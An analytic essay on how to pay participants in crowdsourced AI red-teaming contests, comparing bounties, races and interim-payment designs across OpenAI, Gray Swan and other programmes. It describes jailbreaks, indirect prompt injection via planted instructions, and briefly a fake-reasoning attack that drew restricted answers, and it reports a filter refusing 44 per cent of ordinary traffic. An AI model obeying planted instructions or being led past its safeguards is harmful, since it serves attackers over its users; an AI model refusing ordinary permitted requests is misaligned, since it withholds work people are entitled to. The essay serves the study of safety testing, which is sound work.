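# Interim payments and stop-anytime prizes for crowdsourced AI red-teaming

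## What crowdsourced red-teaming is, and why effort is hard to buy

In crowdsourced red-teaming, a company pays outsiders to look for ways to make its AI systems misbehave. Developers train large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, and often add separate filters that block dangerous answers. These safeguards fail in ways their builders did not foresee, and a crowd of outsiders with different habits and skills can find failures that staff would miss.

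Red-teaming means testing something by acting as its opponent (Weedon, 2025, *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*). For example, a red-teamer might spend a day trying to get a bank's chatbot to reveal another customer's balance.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards, so that a chatbot explains, say, how to build a bomb after refusing the same question asked plainly. A universal jailbreak is one method that defeats the safeguards across a set of forbidden questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is a report from the AI company Anthropic on filters against requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It treats universal jailbreaks as a particular worry because making such a weapon takes many steps, and an amateur who cannot check the answers needs a method that works reliably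 for nearly all of them.

A bug bounty is a standing offer of money for reports of flaws. OpenAI's security bounty now pays up to $172,000 for an exceptional critical finding, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). The company runs a second bounty for misuse and safety problems that are not conventional security holes. *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that this bounty excludes jailbreaks too, but that OpenAI periodically invites researchers to private campaigns for them.

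A jailbreak competition gathers many people to attack the same AI models for prizes, usually between set dates. Many events with this name are about hijacking, in which an outsider plants instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent later reads and obeys. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on one such event, held on the platform of the AI security firm Gray Swan, in which 464 people attacked 13 models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and broke every model at least once. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues for holding such events because real attackers keep adapting, so a fixed set of test attacks becomes outdated.

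More money is going into crowdsourced red-teaming. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of Gray Swan's hijacking competition between late 2025 and August 2026, and describes a further three-week public challenge that several AI developers are jointly sponsoring. Gray Swan's *Latest News* announces a $300,000 challenge in October 2026 with the "largest-ever prize pool". This presumably means Gray Swan's largest, since OpenAI put up $500,000 for a contest in 2025, according to Weedon.

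### Hidden effort

The organiser of such a scheme, the company or body that runs and pays for it, sees the reports that participants send in. It can't see how long they searched, how hard they thought, or whether they searched at all. Economists call this hidden effort. If forty capable participants send no reports, the organiser can't tell whether they tried to break the system and failed or never tried.

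Anthropic owned the platform and logged every query in its first large bounty on universal jailbreaks, but it could still only roughly estimate how many hours participants worked. It picked 405 people from 800 applicants. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 of them were active, using a low bar of 15 queries and three blocks by the filters. To estimate hours, they divided the usage logs into fixed time slots, credited each participant with every slot that contained any activity, and calibrated the totals against a survey. They paid $50 per survey response and told people that the money did not depend on the hours they claimed. They arrived at 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, and warn that the self-reports may have inflated the estimate. The programme paid out $95,000 in all, so across that interval an hour of search cost Anthropic between $13 and $29.

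Participants in that bounty filed 113 reports, none of which got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. They spent about 3,000 hours by the low estimate, so their failure probably reflects a strong system, though one so cautious that it also refused 44 per cent of ordinary traffic.

A later Anthropic bounty is a better warning that an organiser relying only on bounty results can overestimate a system's safety. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of filters that uses less compute than the earlier one, against which participants sent 569,000 queries. No single jailbreak got answers to all the target questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give. But according to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial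 effort and automated tools. This doesn't prove that bounty participants put in too little effort, since the outside experts may simply have been more skilled or better equipped.

Paying for visible activity is a poor way to buy effort. In the Gray Swan competition, participants could try an attack repeatedly before asking for a verdict, and after removing duplicates the researchers counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. Such counts leave out the time someone spends away from the keyboard working out a good idea, and once money depends on the count, anyone can raise it by sending junk.

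### What the organiser would buy if she could see everything

The first best is the outcome the organiser would reach if she could see and control everyone's effort, and it is the standard against which every real scheme is judged. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu) works it out for a search for something that may not exist. Let *p* be the current probability that a serious flaw exists, λ the chance that one unit of effort finds it if it does, *v* the value of finding it and *c* the cost of a unit of effort. Everyone should search as long as nobody has succeeded and *p* × λ × *v* is at least *c*. Fruitless search lowers *p*, so if nobody succeeds, everyone should stop once *p* falls below *c*/(λ*v*).

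An example with invented numbers shows how hidden effort affects this rule. A find is worth $200,000 to the organiser. One person's week of search costs $2,000 and has a 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw if there is one. The organiser initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a flaw exists. She should stop the search when that probability drops below 20 per cent.

Now suppose five participants report nothing for six weeks, and she cannot tell how many of them searched. If all five searched independently throughout, 30 person-weeks of searching have found nothing, and Bayes' rule lowers the probability to about 18 per cent, so she should stop. If only two of them searched, the total is 12 person-weeks and the probability is still about 35 per cent. Another person-week would then be worth around $3,500 and cost $2,000, so stopping would be a mistake.

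She wants full effort from participants, meaning that every participant searches in every period when the design requires it. Shirking is staying in the contest and collecting whatever it pays for being there, without searching. The 222 invited people who fell below Anthropic's bar for activity cost it almost nothing, because the bounty paid for reports. If it had paid every invited person a weekly sum, the 222 would have cost more in total than the 183 who took part.

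The last term is rent, the amount a participant expects to earn beyond the cost of their effort. Someone who puts in $2,000 worth of time for a one-in-ten chance at $50,000 expects $5,000, so their rent is $3,000. Rent gives participants a reason to sign up, but the organiser might have saved that money by offering a smaller prize. Economists who design contests usually try to eliminate it. *Optimal Feedback in Contests* says that one advantage of having people compete for one prize is that the designer can spend her budget exactly and give away no rents.

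### Four ordinary ways to pay

Paying by the hour, as one would pay a contractor, rewards presence. A participant who logs in and types now and then earns as much as one who searches in earnest. The organiser can ask for timesheets, but then pay depends on what participants report, a link that Anthropic took care to break in its survey.

Most bug bounties pay **per accepted report**. An idle participant earns nothing, but neither does an honest one who searches a strong system and finds no flaws. That unpaid search can take many hours. In the tests that Cunningham and colleagues describe, four jailbreaks got an older system to answer every target question with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and their finders reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Only one jailbreak did the same against a stronger filter, and it took 100 hours. Given those odds, sensible participants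 tend to look for shallow, plentiful flaws instead. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's safety bounty excludes issues that are easy to find or already widely known, which suggests that people do submit them.

In a **race**, the first participant to meet a standard set in advance wins. The attraction is that nobody keeps working after the winning find. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) was close to a pure race, offering $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to clear five preset questions about biological safety. OpenAI (2026) has since turned it into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward.

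A drawback of prizes is that the organiser must know beforehand what she wants. Netflix offered $1 million to whoever improved the accuracy of its film recommendations by 10 per cent. Someone succeeded, but the company then decided that the gain was not worth the engineering needed to use it, according to the American Economic Association's *Incentivizing innovation* (2020).

Organisers of AI contests have also worked out partway through what they wanted. One contest at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, asked participants to find flaws in an open language model that its documentation had not disclosed. According to a competitor's account published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the organisers changed the instructions on the second day. They added a harder tier that required statistical evidence over hundreds of samples, and they required submissions in English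 because the judges had trouble grading other languages. That competitor won the grand prize for showing that the model gave unreliable legal advice, a use the documentation did not mention. The contest could change its rules because it had judges and several bounties. A race might have ended on the first day, with the prize going to a less important flaw.

In a **fixed-deadline contest**, the best entry at a set date wins. The organiser doesn't need a precise standard, because she can compare the entries she receives. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* resembled this format. It ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with a pool of $171,800 and expert judges from the British and American government AI institutes, but it also released new targets and more prize money each week.

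If the deadline is too early, the contest ends before anyone has found the flaw, but if it is too late, participants keep searching after one of them has found what the sponsor needs. This duplicates work and makes the sponsor wait for a result she could already be using. The delay is arguably worse in red-teaming than in most research contests, because when the system is already on the market, anyone can exploit the flaw in the meantime.

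### A contest that pays while it runs

In *Designing Dynamic Research Contests*, Benkert and Letina (2020) propose a contest with no written standard or end date. While the contest runs, every participant receives the same fixed interim payment each period, whatever they have found. The organiser may stop in any period, but must pay a final prize when she does. In their model, this contest achieves the first best, and no other design would be better for the organiser. Participants search because they want the final prize. Letina told the American Economic Association that the interim payments give the organiser the right incentive to stop, since every period of delay costs her money. He also said he would like to see somebody try the design in the real world.

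A red-teaming programme would strain it in ways that a contest for a better film-recommendation formula might not. One difficulty is correlated discoveries, which several participants tend to make at around the same time because they search in similar ways. CAISI reports that some families of attack carried over from one model and scenario to others, possibly because the models share underlying weaknesses. If so, many participants are probably searching in the same few places, and the fifth to search there adds less than the first.

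Some findings are also hard to verify. The right to stop at any time is worth little to an organiser who cannot tell whether a report is a qualifying find, meaning one good enough that she should stop. The judges at DEF CON could not always grade the reports they received.

Free-riding is another problem. Participants have less reason to search if they expect someone else to make the find or can build on what others have disclosed, and under this design they still receive the interim payment while they wait.

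## Deciding what the contest should buy

An organiser might want one decisive break from a red-teaming contest, such as a universal jailbreak serious enough to delay a launch. She might want many distinct breaks, so that her engineers can fix them or train the model to resist them. Or she might want evidence that capable people searched hard and found nothing. Each goal calls for a different way of paying, so she should choose one before setting the size of the prize.

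The choice depends partly on how strong the system already is. In the early days of Gray Swan's Arena, a contest platform that opened in September 2024, clever participants could usually jailbreak even the best-guarded chatbots within about a day (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Developers would have learned very little from offering a prize for a single break, since they could be almost sure that somebody would win it.

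Models are harder to break now, but at least one successful attack is often still very likely. In the hijacking competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 8.5 per cent of attempts succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5 per cent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Participants made about 21,000 attempts per model on average, so even the lower rate would mean about a hundred successes. The rules helped the attackers by letting them see the agent's whole conversation beforehand. Universal jailbreaks against specialised weapons filters are much rarer, so an organiser can still learn something from a contest to find one.

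### One decisive break

Suppose a company will postpone a launch if anyone finds a universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons. Once one is found, another wouldn't change the decision. A single prize suits this goal because all the money rewards the first find, and the organiser can end the search as soon as she has it. A race is enough if she can define a qualifying find in advance. Otherwise, an interim-payment contest lets her judge finds as they arrive.

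The Netflix Prize produced a winner that the company didn't think worth using, because the written standard covered only accuracy and left out the engineering work. Accuracy mattered because Netflix was still posting DVDs at the time, and a customer who got a bad recommendation might wait weeks for a better film. Under an interim-payment contest, as the American Economic Association explains, an organiser in Netflix's position can keep the contest going until someone produces a result she can use. She would have to keep paying the participants while she waited.

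A red-teaming race can fail in the same way. Suppose a company offers $25,000 for the first prompt that gets its model to answer five forbidden questions. The winner exploits a quirk in one version of the app, and an engineer fixes it in an afternoon. The company has spent its prize money, and the other contestants have stopped looking for the deeper flaws it was worried about.

Leaving the standard open has a drawback for participants, though. In a race, someone who meets the published target can claim the money, but in a stop-anytime contest the organiser could keep the contest running even after receiving a good jailbreak.

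### Many distinct breaks

A single final prize works badly when the organiser wants many different flaws found. Say a model has twenty flaws, and fixing each one before launch is worth $20,000 to her. If she offers $50,000 and stops at the first find, she has paid $50,000 for a fix worth $20,000, and nineteen flaws remain. If she instead keeps the contest open and promises the money to whoever finds the most, a participant who is ten finds behind has no reason to continue, and the leader has little reason to.

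Paying for each new flaw is better, because a participant who has already found one still gains from finding another. Suppose the organiser pays $5,000 per flaw and a day of searching costs a participant $400. He will continue as long as his chance of finding a new flaw that day is above 8 per cent. For the organiser, the search is worth its cost until the chance drops to 2 per cent, so at this price participants will give up on the hard flaws too early. She can raise the price as the easy flaws run out, but participants who expect this may delay reporting flaws until the price rises.

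She also has to decide what counts as new. A study described in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) gives her a reason not to count every success. Researchers ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. One produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tried three unfamiliar attacks on both copies. In the worst case, the attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection, and on 11 against the other copy.

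The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the larger set mostly contained more copies. The test was small, and they had picked those 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, but Help Net Security reports the same pattern in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried. The tools were automated, but a person who earns money for each success also has an obvious reason to reuse tricks.

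A weak check for duplicates won't prevent it. One of the tools had a built-in requirement to vary its attacks, which it met by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. In the Gray Swan hijacking competition, the researchers removed duplicates by comparing digital fingerprints of the attack texts, so changing a single character was enough to make a text count as new. The 8,648 successes they counted are therefore different texts, but may contain far fewer ideas. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. The $40,000 prize pool works out to less than $5 per success, but probably much more per idea.

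To address this, the automated study gave its attack tool an extra reward whenever it succeeded with a technique it hadn't used before. An organiser could pay people on the same principle, provided her judges can tell one technique from another.

### Evidence that a serious search found nothing

Prizes pose a different problem for a company that hopes its system is safe, because participants know they will earn nothing if they find nothing. Someone who thinks that 100 hours of work would give her a 10 per cent chance at a $50,000 reward expects to earn $50 an hour. If the system's good reputation lowers her estimate to 2 per cent, she expects $10 an hour and will probably do something else. The safer people believe a system is, the less they search it, so a lack of reported flaws becomes weaker evidence that it is safe.

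According to a Gray Swan list of its contests, a long-running Arena contest for jailbreaks that work in a single message had paid out $38,000 of its $42,000. It isn't clear why the other $4,000 was unclaimed. The remaining targets may have been very strong, or participants may have moved on to contests with more money.

An organiser who wants this kind of evidence has to pay for the search itself. The most direct way is to hire vetted red-teamers, log their work and add a bonus for success. Interim payments could also help by keeping capable people in the contest during a long stretch without finds. The organiser would still owe the final prize if she stopped without a qualifying find, but that is reasonable here because an honest failed search is what she set out to buy. How much confidence such a search should give her is a statistical question, and the answer depends on how hard people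 tried.

### How OpenAI pays for biological jailbreaks

OpenAI's bio bounties mostly pay for one decisive break. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, meaning a single prompt that cleared ten questions about biological and chemical safety. It also offered $10,000 to the first team to clear them with several prompts, which gave participants a fallback if a universal jailbreak proved too difficult.

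The GPT-5.5 version in 2026 dropped that second prize and cut the ten questions to five. To win, a participant needed one prompt that worked from a fresh chat in the Codex desktop app without triggering moderation. OpenAI kept the right to make smaller awards for partial success. It invited red-teamers from a vetted list and took applications from others until 22 June. Every prompt, answer and finding was covered by a non-disclosure agreement.

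OpenAI's standing programme, announced on 9 July 2026, covers models from GPT-5.6 onwards and offers a $50,000 reward. The higher reward also applied to GPT-5.5 until testing of that model ended on 27 July. Anyone who had withheld a GPT-5.5 jailbreak since June therefore gained by waiting, provided nobody else reported one first.

The new announcement offers the reward for "a universal jailbreak", whereas the earlier rules specified the first. OpenAI could now be paying for every accepted report, as it does in its separate security and safety bounties, or only for the first universal jailbreak of each model. Participants need to know which, because under an NDA someone could spend 100 hours working toward a prize that another participant has already won. The secrecy also means that outsiders can't treat the lack of a public winner as evidence that the safeguards held.

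### HackAPrompt and Kaggle

In 2025, the training company Learn Prompting ran HackAPrompt 2.0, a public jailbreak competition that OpenAI sponsored and beginners could enter. In *HackAPrompt 2.0 x OpenAI*, Yanni announced a $50,000 track on chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, and a later $60,000 track on AI agents and other targets.

Learn Prompting split the weapons money into $15,000 for successful jailbreaks, $20,000 for the shortest ones and $15,000 for the funniest, strangest or most unusual. Length is easy to measure, and a short prompt may show more clearly why an attack works. But a long jailbreak that produces usable weapons instructions is more dangerous than a short one that produces vague instructions, so paying the most for shortness risks repeating Netflix's mistake.

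The organisers changed the contest partway through. In Learn Prompting's *4 New CBRNE Challenges + a $65,000 Prize Pool*, they announced more money, a later deadline and three challenges for universal jailbreaks. They also added a bonus round of 18 harmful requests, in which a submission counted for less as more people solved the same challenge. This is a good way to steer people towards neglected targets, though someone could still use one trick on all 18.

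OpenAI's $500,000 contest in August 2025 relied on human judgement instead of counts. The target was gpt-oss-20b, a model small enough to run on most laptops. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI launched the contest on Kaggle, a data science competition platform. Teams of up to five had 21 days to submit a single entry, according to Turkmenportal, and an expert panel would choose ten winners of $50,000 each. The contest description in *Red‑Teaming Challenge* allowed up to five distinct issues per entry, each with a reproducible report.

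Ten equal prizes suit an organiser who wants several substantial findings. They give a team little reason to pad its entry with near-copies, and they keep more teams in contention than one large prize would. The odds of winning a prize were still poor. Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* reports more than 600 submissions, which works out at less than $833 of prize money per entry before a team divided its share.

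Durner, who presented his own findings at the closing workshop, also describes a project that a count of successful attacks would have undervalued. Charles Ye and a teammate added made-up reasoning to a user's message, such as a note that people with a lucky coin may receive restricted information. They showed that the model's internal activity resembled the activity produced by its own reasoning about policy. The attack also worked on o4-mini, another OpenAI model. It might score as one or two breaks on a leaderboard, but an engineer could learn much more from it than from fifty rewordings of a known trick.

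### Gray Swan's shared pools

Gray Swan mostly pays for numbers of breaks. For its $171,800 contest in March and April 2025, Gray Swan published a full split:

- $86,000 for the participants with the most breaks, in weekly and overall rankings
- $45,000 in pools divided equally among successful breaks
- $25,800 in $300 bonuses for the first person to break a given model on all of a week's targets
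- $10,000 for finding harmless requests that models wrongly refused
- $5,000 for newcomers, at $100 each for the first 50 to succeed

About three quarters of the money therefore depended on counts, and 15 per cent went to small races. Participants could score only once for each target on each model, which stopped them from resubmitting the same success. But they could earn again by using the same trick on a different model. Paying for this makes sense if the sponsors want to know which models are vulnerable to the trick, but less sense if they want new tricks.

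Dividing a fixed pool has the advantage of automatically paying more for harder breaks. In another Arena contest, Gray Swan set aside $3,000 for each of five models. Participants broke the weakest model 1,723 times, at $1.74 per break, and the strongest 271 times, at $11.07 per break. The organiser didn't have to know in advance which model would be hardest. The drawback for participants is that every new success lowers the value of the earlier ones, so nobody knows what a break is worth until the final count.

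The price per violation can be very low. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the research organisation FAR.AI's website, describes what appears to be the $171,800 contest and reports 60,000 violations from more than 2 million attempts. That comes to less than $3 of prize money per violation.

Smaller and later contests kept some of these features. Gray Swan's *Dangerous Reasoning Challenge*, held in May 2025, had an unpaid warm-up week, then offered $15,000 for the most breaks and $5,000 for being first. Gray Swan said it would release the prize rules for its $100,000 hacking contest that autumn, the *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025), only once the competition began, so people had to decide whether to set aside time without knowing what would earn a prize.

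The largest Arena contest so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, opened on 20 October 2026 with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Kahn reports that Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November. Gray Swan's announcement gives the total without a breakdown, so it is unclear how much went to counts, rankings or first finds.

### The programmes side by side

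| Programme | Main goal | Format and prize rule | Who may enter | End date | Confidentiality | Paid before the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 bio bounty | One decisive break | Race: $25,000 to the first universal jailbreak | Vetted invitees and applicants | 27 July 2026 | NDA | Nothing for searching; partial awards possible |
| OpenAI: standing bio bounty | One decisive break per model | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak; race or bounty unclear | Accepted applicants | None set | NDA | Nothing for searching; partial awards possible |
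| Learn Prompting: HackAPrompt 2.0, weapons track | Many breaks | Fixed deadline: pool for successes, prizes for short and unusual ones | Open to beginners | 19 June 2025, after an extension | No rule in the launch announcement | No |
| Turkmenportal: Kaggle gpt-oss contest | Several substantial findings | Fixed deadline: ten awards of $50,000 | Teams of up to five | 21 days after 5 August 2025 | Write-ups on Kaggle | No |
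| Gray Swan: Agent Red-Teaming | Many breaks | Mostly a pool and rankings by count, with small races | Open, one account each | 6 April 2025 | Private until 30 days after the end | Weekly prizes, for breaks only |
| Gray Swan: Dangerous Reasoning | Many breaks | Rankings by count, with small races | Open, one account each | 31 May 2025 | Private until 30 days after the end | Weekly prizes, for breaks only |
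| Kahn: Indirect Prompt Injection Black | Probably many breaks | $300,000 pool, split unclear | Public platform | Scenarios until 2 November 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |

### Whether anyone uses interim payments

None of these programmes is known to use either constant interim payments or a stop-anytime final prize. The table isn't exhaustive and could miss private schemes. Kahn reports that Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI developers, where vetted participants sign NDAs, and outsiders can't easily learn how they are paid. Amazon's Nova AI Challenge, a tournament for university teams, comes closer in one respect, because it funds teams before they produce results.

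Gray Swan's weekly prizes look a little like interim payments but create different incentives, because a participant who searches all week and finds nothing receives nothing. HackAPrompt's extension has some of the flexibility of a stop-anytime rule, but Learn Prompting didn't owe each participant a further payment for every extra week, so it could delay at little cost. In Benkert and Letina's design, the cost of delay pushes the organiser to stop.

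OpenAI's standing bio bounty would probably be the easiest of these programmes to convert. OpenAI could pay each accepted participant monthly and promise to award the $50,000 prize whenever it ended the search on a given model. It already screens applicants, which is important when every participant is paid. If Gray Swan had paid each of the 464 people in its hijacking competition $500 a week, one week would have cost $232,000, nearly six times the whole prize pool. Open registration would also have attracted people who only wanted the weekly payments.

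## How the interim-payment contest draws full effort

If OpenAI converted its standing bounty in this way, it would need to know how large to make the monthly payments and the final prize. The steps below use a simplified model to reconstruct Benkert and Letina's argument that the design reaches the first best. Their proof may differ in details such as when each payment is due and how the organiser recovers rent.

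### Search as a series of paid draws

Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, considered a sponsor who cannot see how hard researchers work or prove in court how good their results are, so she can't write an enforceable contract that pays for effort or quality. Taylor's solution is a research tournament, a contest with a fixed deadline and a preset prize. The sponsor gains nothing by pretending the entries are poor, because she owes somebody the same sum anyway.

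*Acquisition Reform* (Fullerton, Linster and colleagues, 1999) describes search in Taylor's model. In each period, a firm may pay a cost *C* for one independent random draw from a known distribution of results. The firm submits its best result at the end.

In red-teaming, a draw might be a week spent on a new line of attack, and *C* would be the value of the participant's time for that week. Most weeks produce little, but a few produce a serious jailbreak. The organiser wants one decisive break, so she values only the best find from any participant.

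### When everyone should stop

Suppose *n* participants search at the same time and the best find so far is worth *x* to the organiser. Another period of search costs *nC* in total. If the best new find is worth more than *x*, she gains the difference, and otherwise she gains nothing.

Let *F*(*y*) be the chance that a single draw is worth less than *y*. The chance that all *n* draws are worth less than *y* is *F*(*y*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is worth more is 1 − *F*(*y*)ⁿ. Adding up that chance over every value above *x* gives the expected gain from another period:

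*G*(*x*) = ∫ (1 − *F*(*y*)ⁿ) d*y*, taken over all *y* above *x*

The better the find she already has, the smaller this gain. At some value *z*, the gain exactly equals the cost:

*G*(*z*) = *nC*

This *z* is the efficient threshold. Everyone should search until somebody's find passes it, and then everyone should stop. The organiser only needs to look one period ahead, because the best find she has so far never gets worse. If another period of search isn't worthwhile now, it won't be later.

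This example uses the invented organiser from earlier, except that everybody now knows a serious flaw exists. Five participants each have a 5 per cent chance per week of finding a jailbreak worth $200,000, and a week of each person's time costs $2,000. They may also find lesser jailbreaks, worth up to $100,000. The chance that at least one of the five finds the $200,000 jailbreak in a given week is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 22.6 per cent.

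If she already has a $100,000 jailbreak, another week offers a 22.6 per cent chance of gaining another $100,000. The expected gain is about $22,600 and the week costs $10,000, so she should keep searching. The threshold is about $156,000, so only the $200,000 jailbreak qualifies.

This rule assumes that all five people search at the same time. If there were no hurry, having one person search at a time would be cheaper, taking 20 weeks on average and costing $40,000. With five searching at once, the average falls to 4.4 weeks and the cost rises to about $44,200, because in the final week some people are searching for something that a colleague is about to find. For a system already on the market, saving nearly four months seems worth the extra $4,200.

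### Why a fixed deadline falls short

In Taylor's tournament, each participant keeps searching until his own best find is good enough, even if a rival found something excellent in the first week.

*Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) works out the effect of this when players can draw as many times as they like. With *N* players, a cost *c* per draw and a prize *W*, each player keeps drawing until they get a result in the top fraction *Nc*/*W* of the distribution. On average, the players' combined search costs equal the prize, so competition reduces their expected profit to zero.

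The organiser would need a prize of $200,000 to make five participants, whose time costs $2,000 a week each, keep searching until each has a find in the top 5 per cent. Together they would spend 100 person-weeks searching, compared with about 22 if everyone stopped at the first such find. She could then choose the best of five good jailbreaks instead of taking the first. But if she only needs to know whether to delay a launch, the four after the first are worth little to her.

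A deadline limits this waste but may come too early. Taylor's best tournament balances overshooting the efficient quality against falling short of it. Ozdenoren and Erkurt summarise his advice as "aim short", meaning the sponsor should get participants to hold out for somewhat less than the efficient threshold, so that they are less likely to miss it.

Taylor also argued against letting everyone enter, because he thought each researcher tries less hard as the field grows. Ozdenoren and Erkurt found an error in his derivation. When draws are cheap and limited in number, an extra rival can make each participant hold out for a better result, although in large enough fields the discouraging effect is stronger.

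People seem to search roughly as Taylor's model predicts, at least in a laboratory. Fullerton and colleagues had 103 undergraduates pay for random numbers between 0 and 999, with a prize in each group for the highest. Most students stopped once they had a high enough number, as the theory predicts, but their thresholds differed. Their average behaviour was still close to the prediction. The fit was worst with many competitors and many periods, where students who searched too much could outweigh those who searched too little.

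The experiment is less reassuring about shirking. At the start of each round, the students received enough money to pay for every draw, and they kept whatever they didn't spend, which gave them a temptation similar to the one interim payments create. But when the researchers tested the theory, they left out rounds in which a student made no draws, which are the rounds most relevant to an organiser worried about shirking.

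### Why the organiser stops at the right time

An interim-payment contest replaces participants' separate decisions about when to stop with a single decision that stops everyone. *Designing Dynamic Research Tournaments* (Letina and Benkert, 2016) calls this a global stopping rule, in contrast to the individual stopping rules in earlier work.

The organiser decides when to end the contest, and she might decide badly. If delay cost her nothing, she would keep the contest open as long as there was any chance of a better find. In red-teaming, she could even fix a reported flaw, leave the contest formally open and never pay the prize.

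Suppose that she owes a final prize *P* whenever she stops, and must pay each participant an interim payment *m* for every further period. She can stop now and pay *P*, or wait one more period and pay *nm* + *P*. The prize appears on both sides, so it makes no difference to her choice. Waiting costs her *nm*, and she will wait only if the expected gain from another round of search is larger:

continue if *G*(*x*) > *nm*

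If she sets the interim payment equal to the cost of search (*m* = *C*), her stopping rule becomes efficient. She then pays exactly what the search costs the participants, so she stops when searching is no longer worth that cost.

In the example, payments of $2,000 make each week cost her $10,000. If she has a $100,000 jailbreak, she continues, because another week is worth $22,600 to her. Once she has the $200,000 jailbreak, she stops. Payments of $5,000 would make each week cost $25,000, so she would stop at the $100,000 jailbreak. Large payments could also tempt a finder to withhold what they found, as the American Economic Association notes.

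This leaves very little for a court to check. A participant only has to show that the contest ran for another month without an interim payment, or that it ended without a prize. In a race, the two sides could argue over whether an entry met the written standard. Here, the organiser's private opinion of a jailbreak can decide when the contest ends, because she saves no money by acting on that opinion dishonestly.

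The prize cancels out exactly only if she doesn't mind when she pays it. In practice she could earn interest by delaying. On a prize of around $54,000, at 5 per cent a year, the interest is about $50 a week, which is tiny compared with $10,000 in interim payments. A company short of cash might value the delay more.

### Why participants search

A participant receives $2,000 a week whether he searches or not, so the final prize has to be large enough to keep him searching.

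Assume that each participant has a chance *q* of making a qualifying find in any period they search, that each search succeeds or fails independently of the others, and that participants value future money as much as present money. The interim payment equals the cost of search, *C*. The contest ends in the first period with a qualifying find, and if several participants succeed in that period, each is equally likely to win.

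If all *n* participants search throughout, the interim payments exactly cover their costs. Each has an equal chance of winning, so each expects to gain *P*/*n*.

Now suppose that one of them skips a single period. He still receives the interim payment and saves the cost of searching, so he is better off by *C*. But he can't win in that period, and one of his rivals might. The contest survives only if all *n* − 1 rivals fail, which has probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹. If it does survive, he is back where he started, with an expected gain of *P*/*n*. He therefore prefers to search if:

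*P*/*n* ≥ *C* + (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹ × *P*/*n*

Collecting the prize terms on one side gives the effort condition:

*P* ≥ *nC* / (1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹)

A participant who plans never to search faces the same comparison. He collects *C* in each period until a rival ends the contest, which takes 1/(1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹) periods on average. The condition therefore requires his fair share of the prize to be at least what he could collect by doing nothing until a rival wins.

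In the example, the prize must be at least $53,900. A shirker would expect to collect interim payments for about 5.4 weeks, or $10,800 in all, which is a fifth of that prize.

Without interim payments, the minimum prize would be *nC* / (1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ), or about $44,200. The payments are included only to control the organiser, and they make it harder to get people to search because they reward anyone who prolongs the contest by doing nothing.

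### Why it takes more than one participant

With a single participant, *n* − 1 is zero, so the denominator in the effort condition is also zero and no prize is large enough. He has no rivals, so he knows he will receive the prize whenever the contest ends, and until then he gets $2,000 a week. Looking for the jailbreak would only end the payments sooner. If he were impatient, he might search to get the prize earlier, but this is a weak motive compared with the fear that someone else will win it.

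An organiser who wants to hire a single expert therefore needs another kind of contract, such as a fee plus a bonus that shrinks over time.

A milder version of the same problem can arise with several participants if they don't believe that the others are searching. The effort condition assumes that all of a participant's rivals are at work. Suppose the organiser in the example offers the minimum prize of $53,900 and one of the five participants shirks. The other four each have a better chance of winning, but the contest also lasts longer with fewer people searching, which makes shirking more profitable. They would need a prize of about $56,100 to keep searching, so at $53,900 a second participant would rather shirk, and then a third.

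A larger prize protects against this. With $80,000 on offer, a participant would still search if only one of his four rivals was active. An organiser who can't observe effort should probably pay for some of that margin, since a prize that is only just large enough depends on every participant trusting the others.

### Who ends up with the money

The contest produces the efficient amount of search, but the organiser pays more than twice what the search costs the participants. Her interim payments average about $44,200, which covers the full cost of the search. She then pays a prize of $53,900, all of which is rent, bringing her total bill to around $98,100.

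A race would be cheaper if she could write down a good standard beforehand. A prize of $44,200 would just cover the participants' expected costs, and she would owe nothing else. So in this example, keeping the standard open costs her an extra $53,900. That may be worth paying if a written standard would probably reward the wrong jailbreak.

Benkert and Letina's claim that no other design is better for the organiser therefore seems to require a way to recover the rent. An entry fee would do that, and Fullerton and colleagues report that Taylor's efficient tournament combines a fee with a limit on the number of competitors. In the example, each participant would pay about $10,800 to join, equal to his expected gain. The five fees add up to the prize, so the organiser couldn't profit by collecting them and stopping on the first day unless she gave the prize to a friend.

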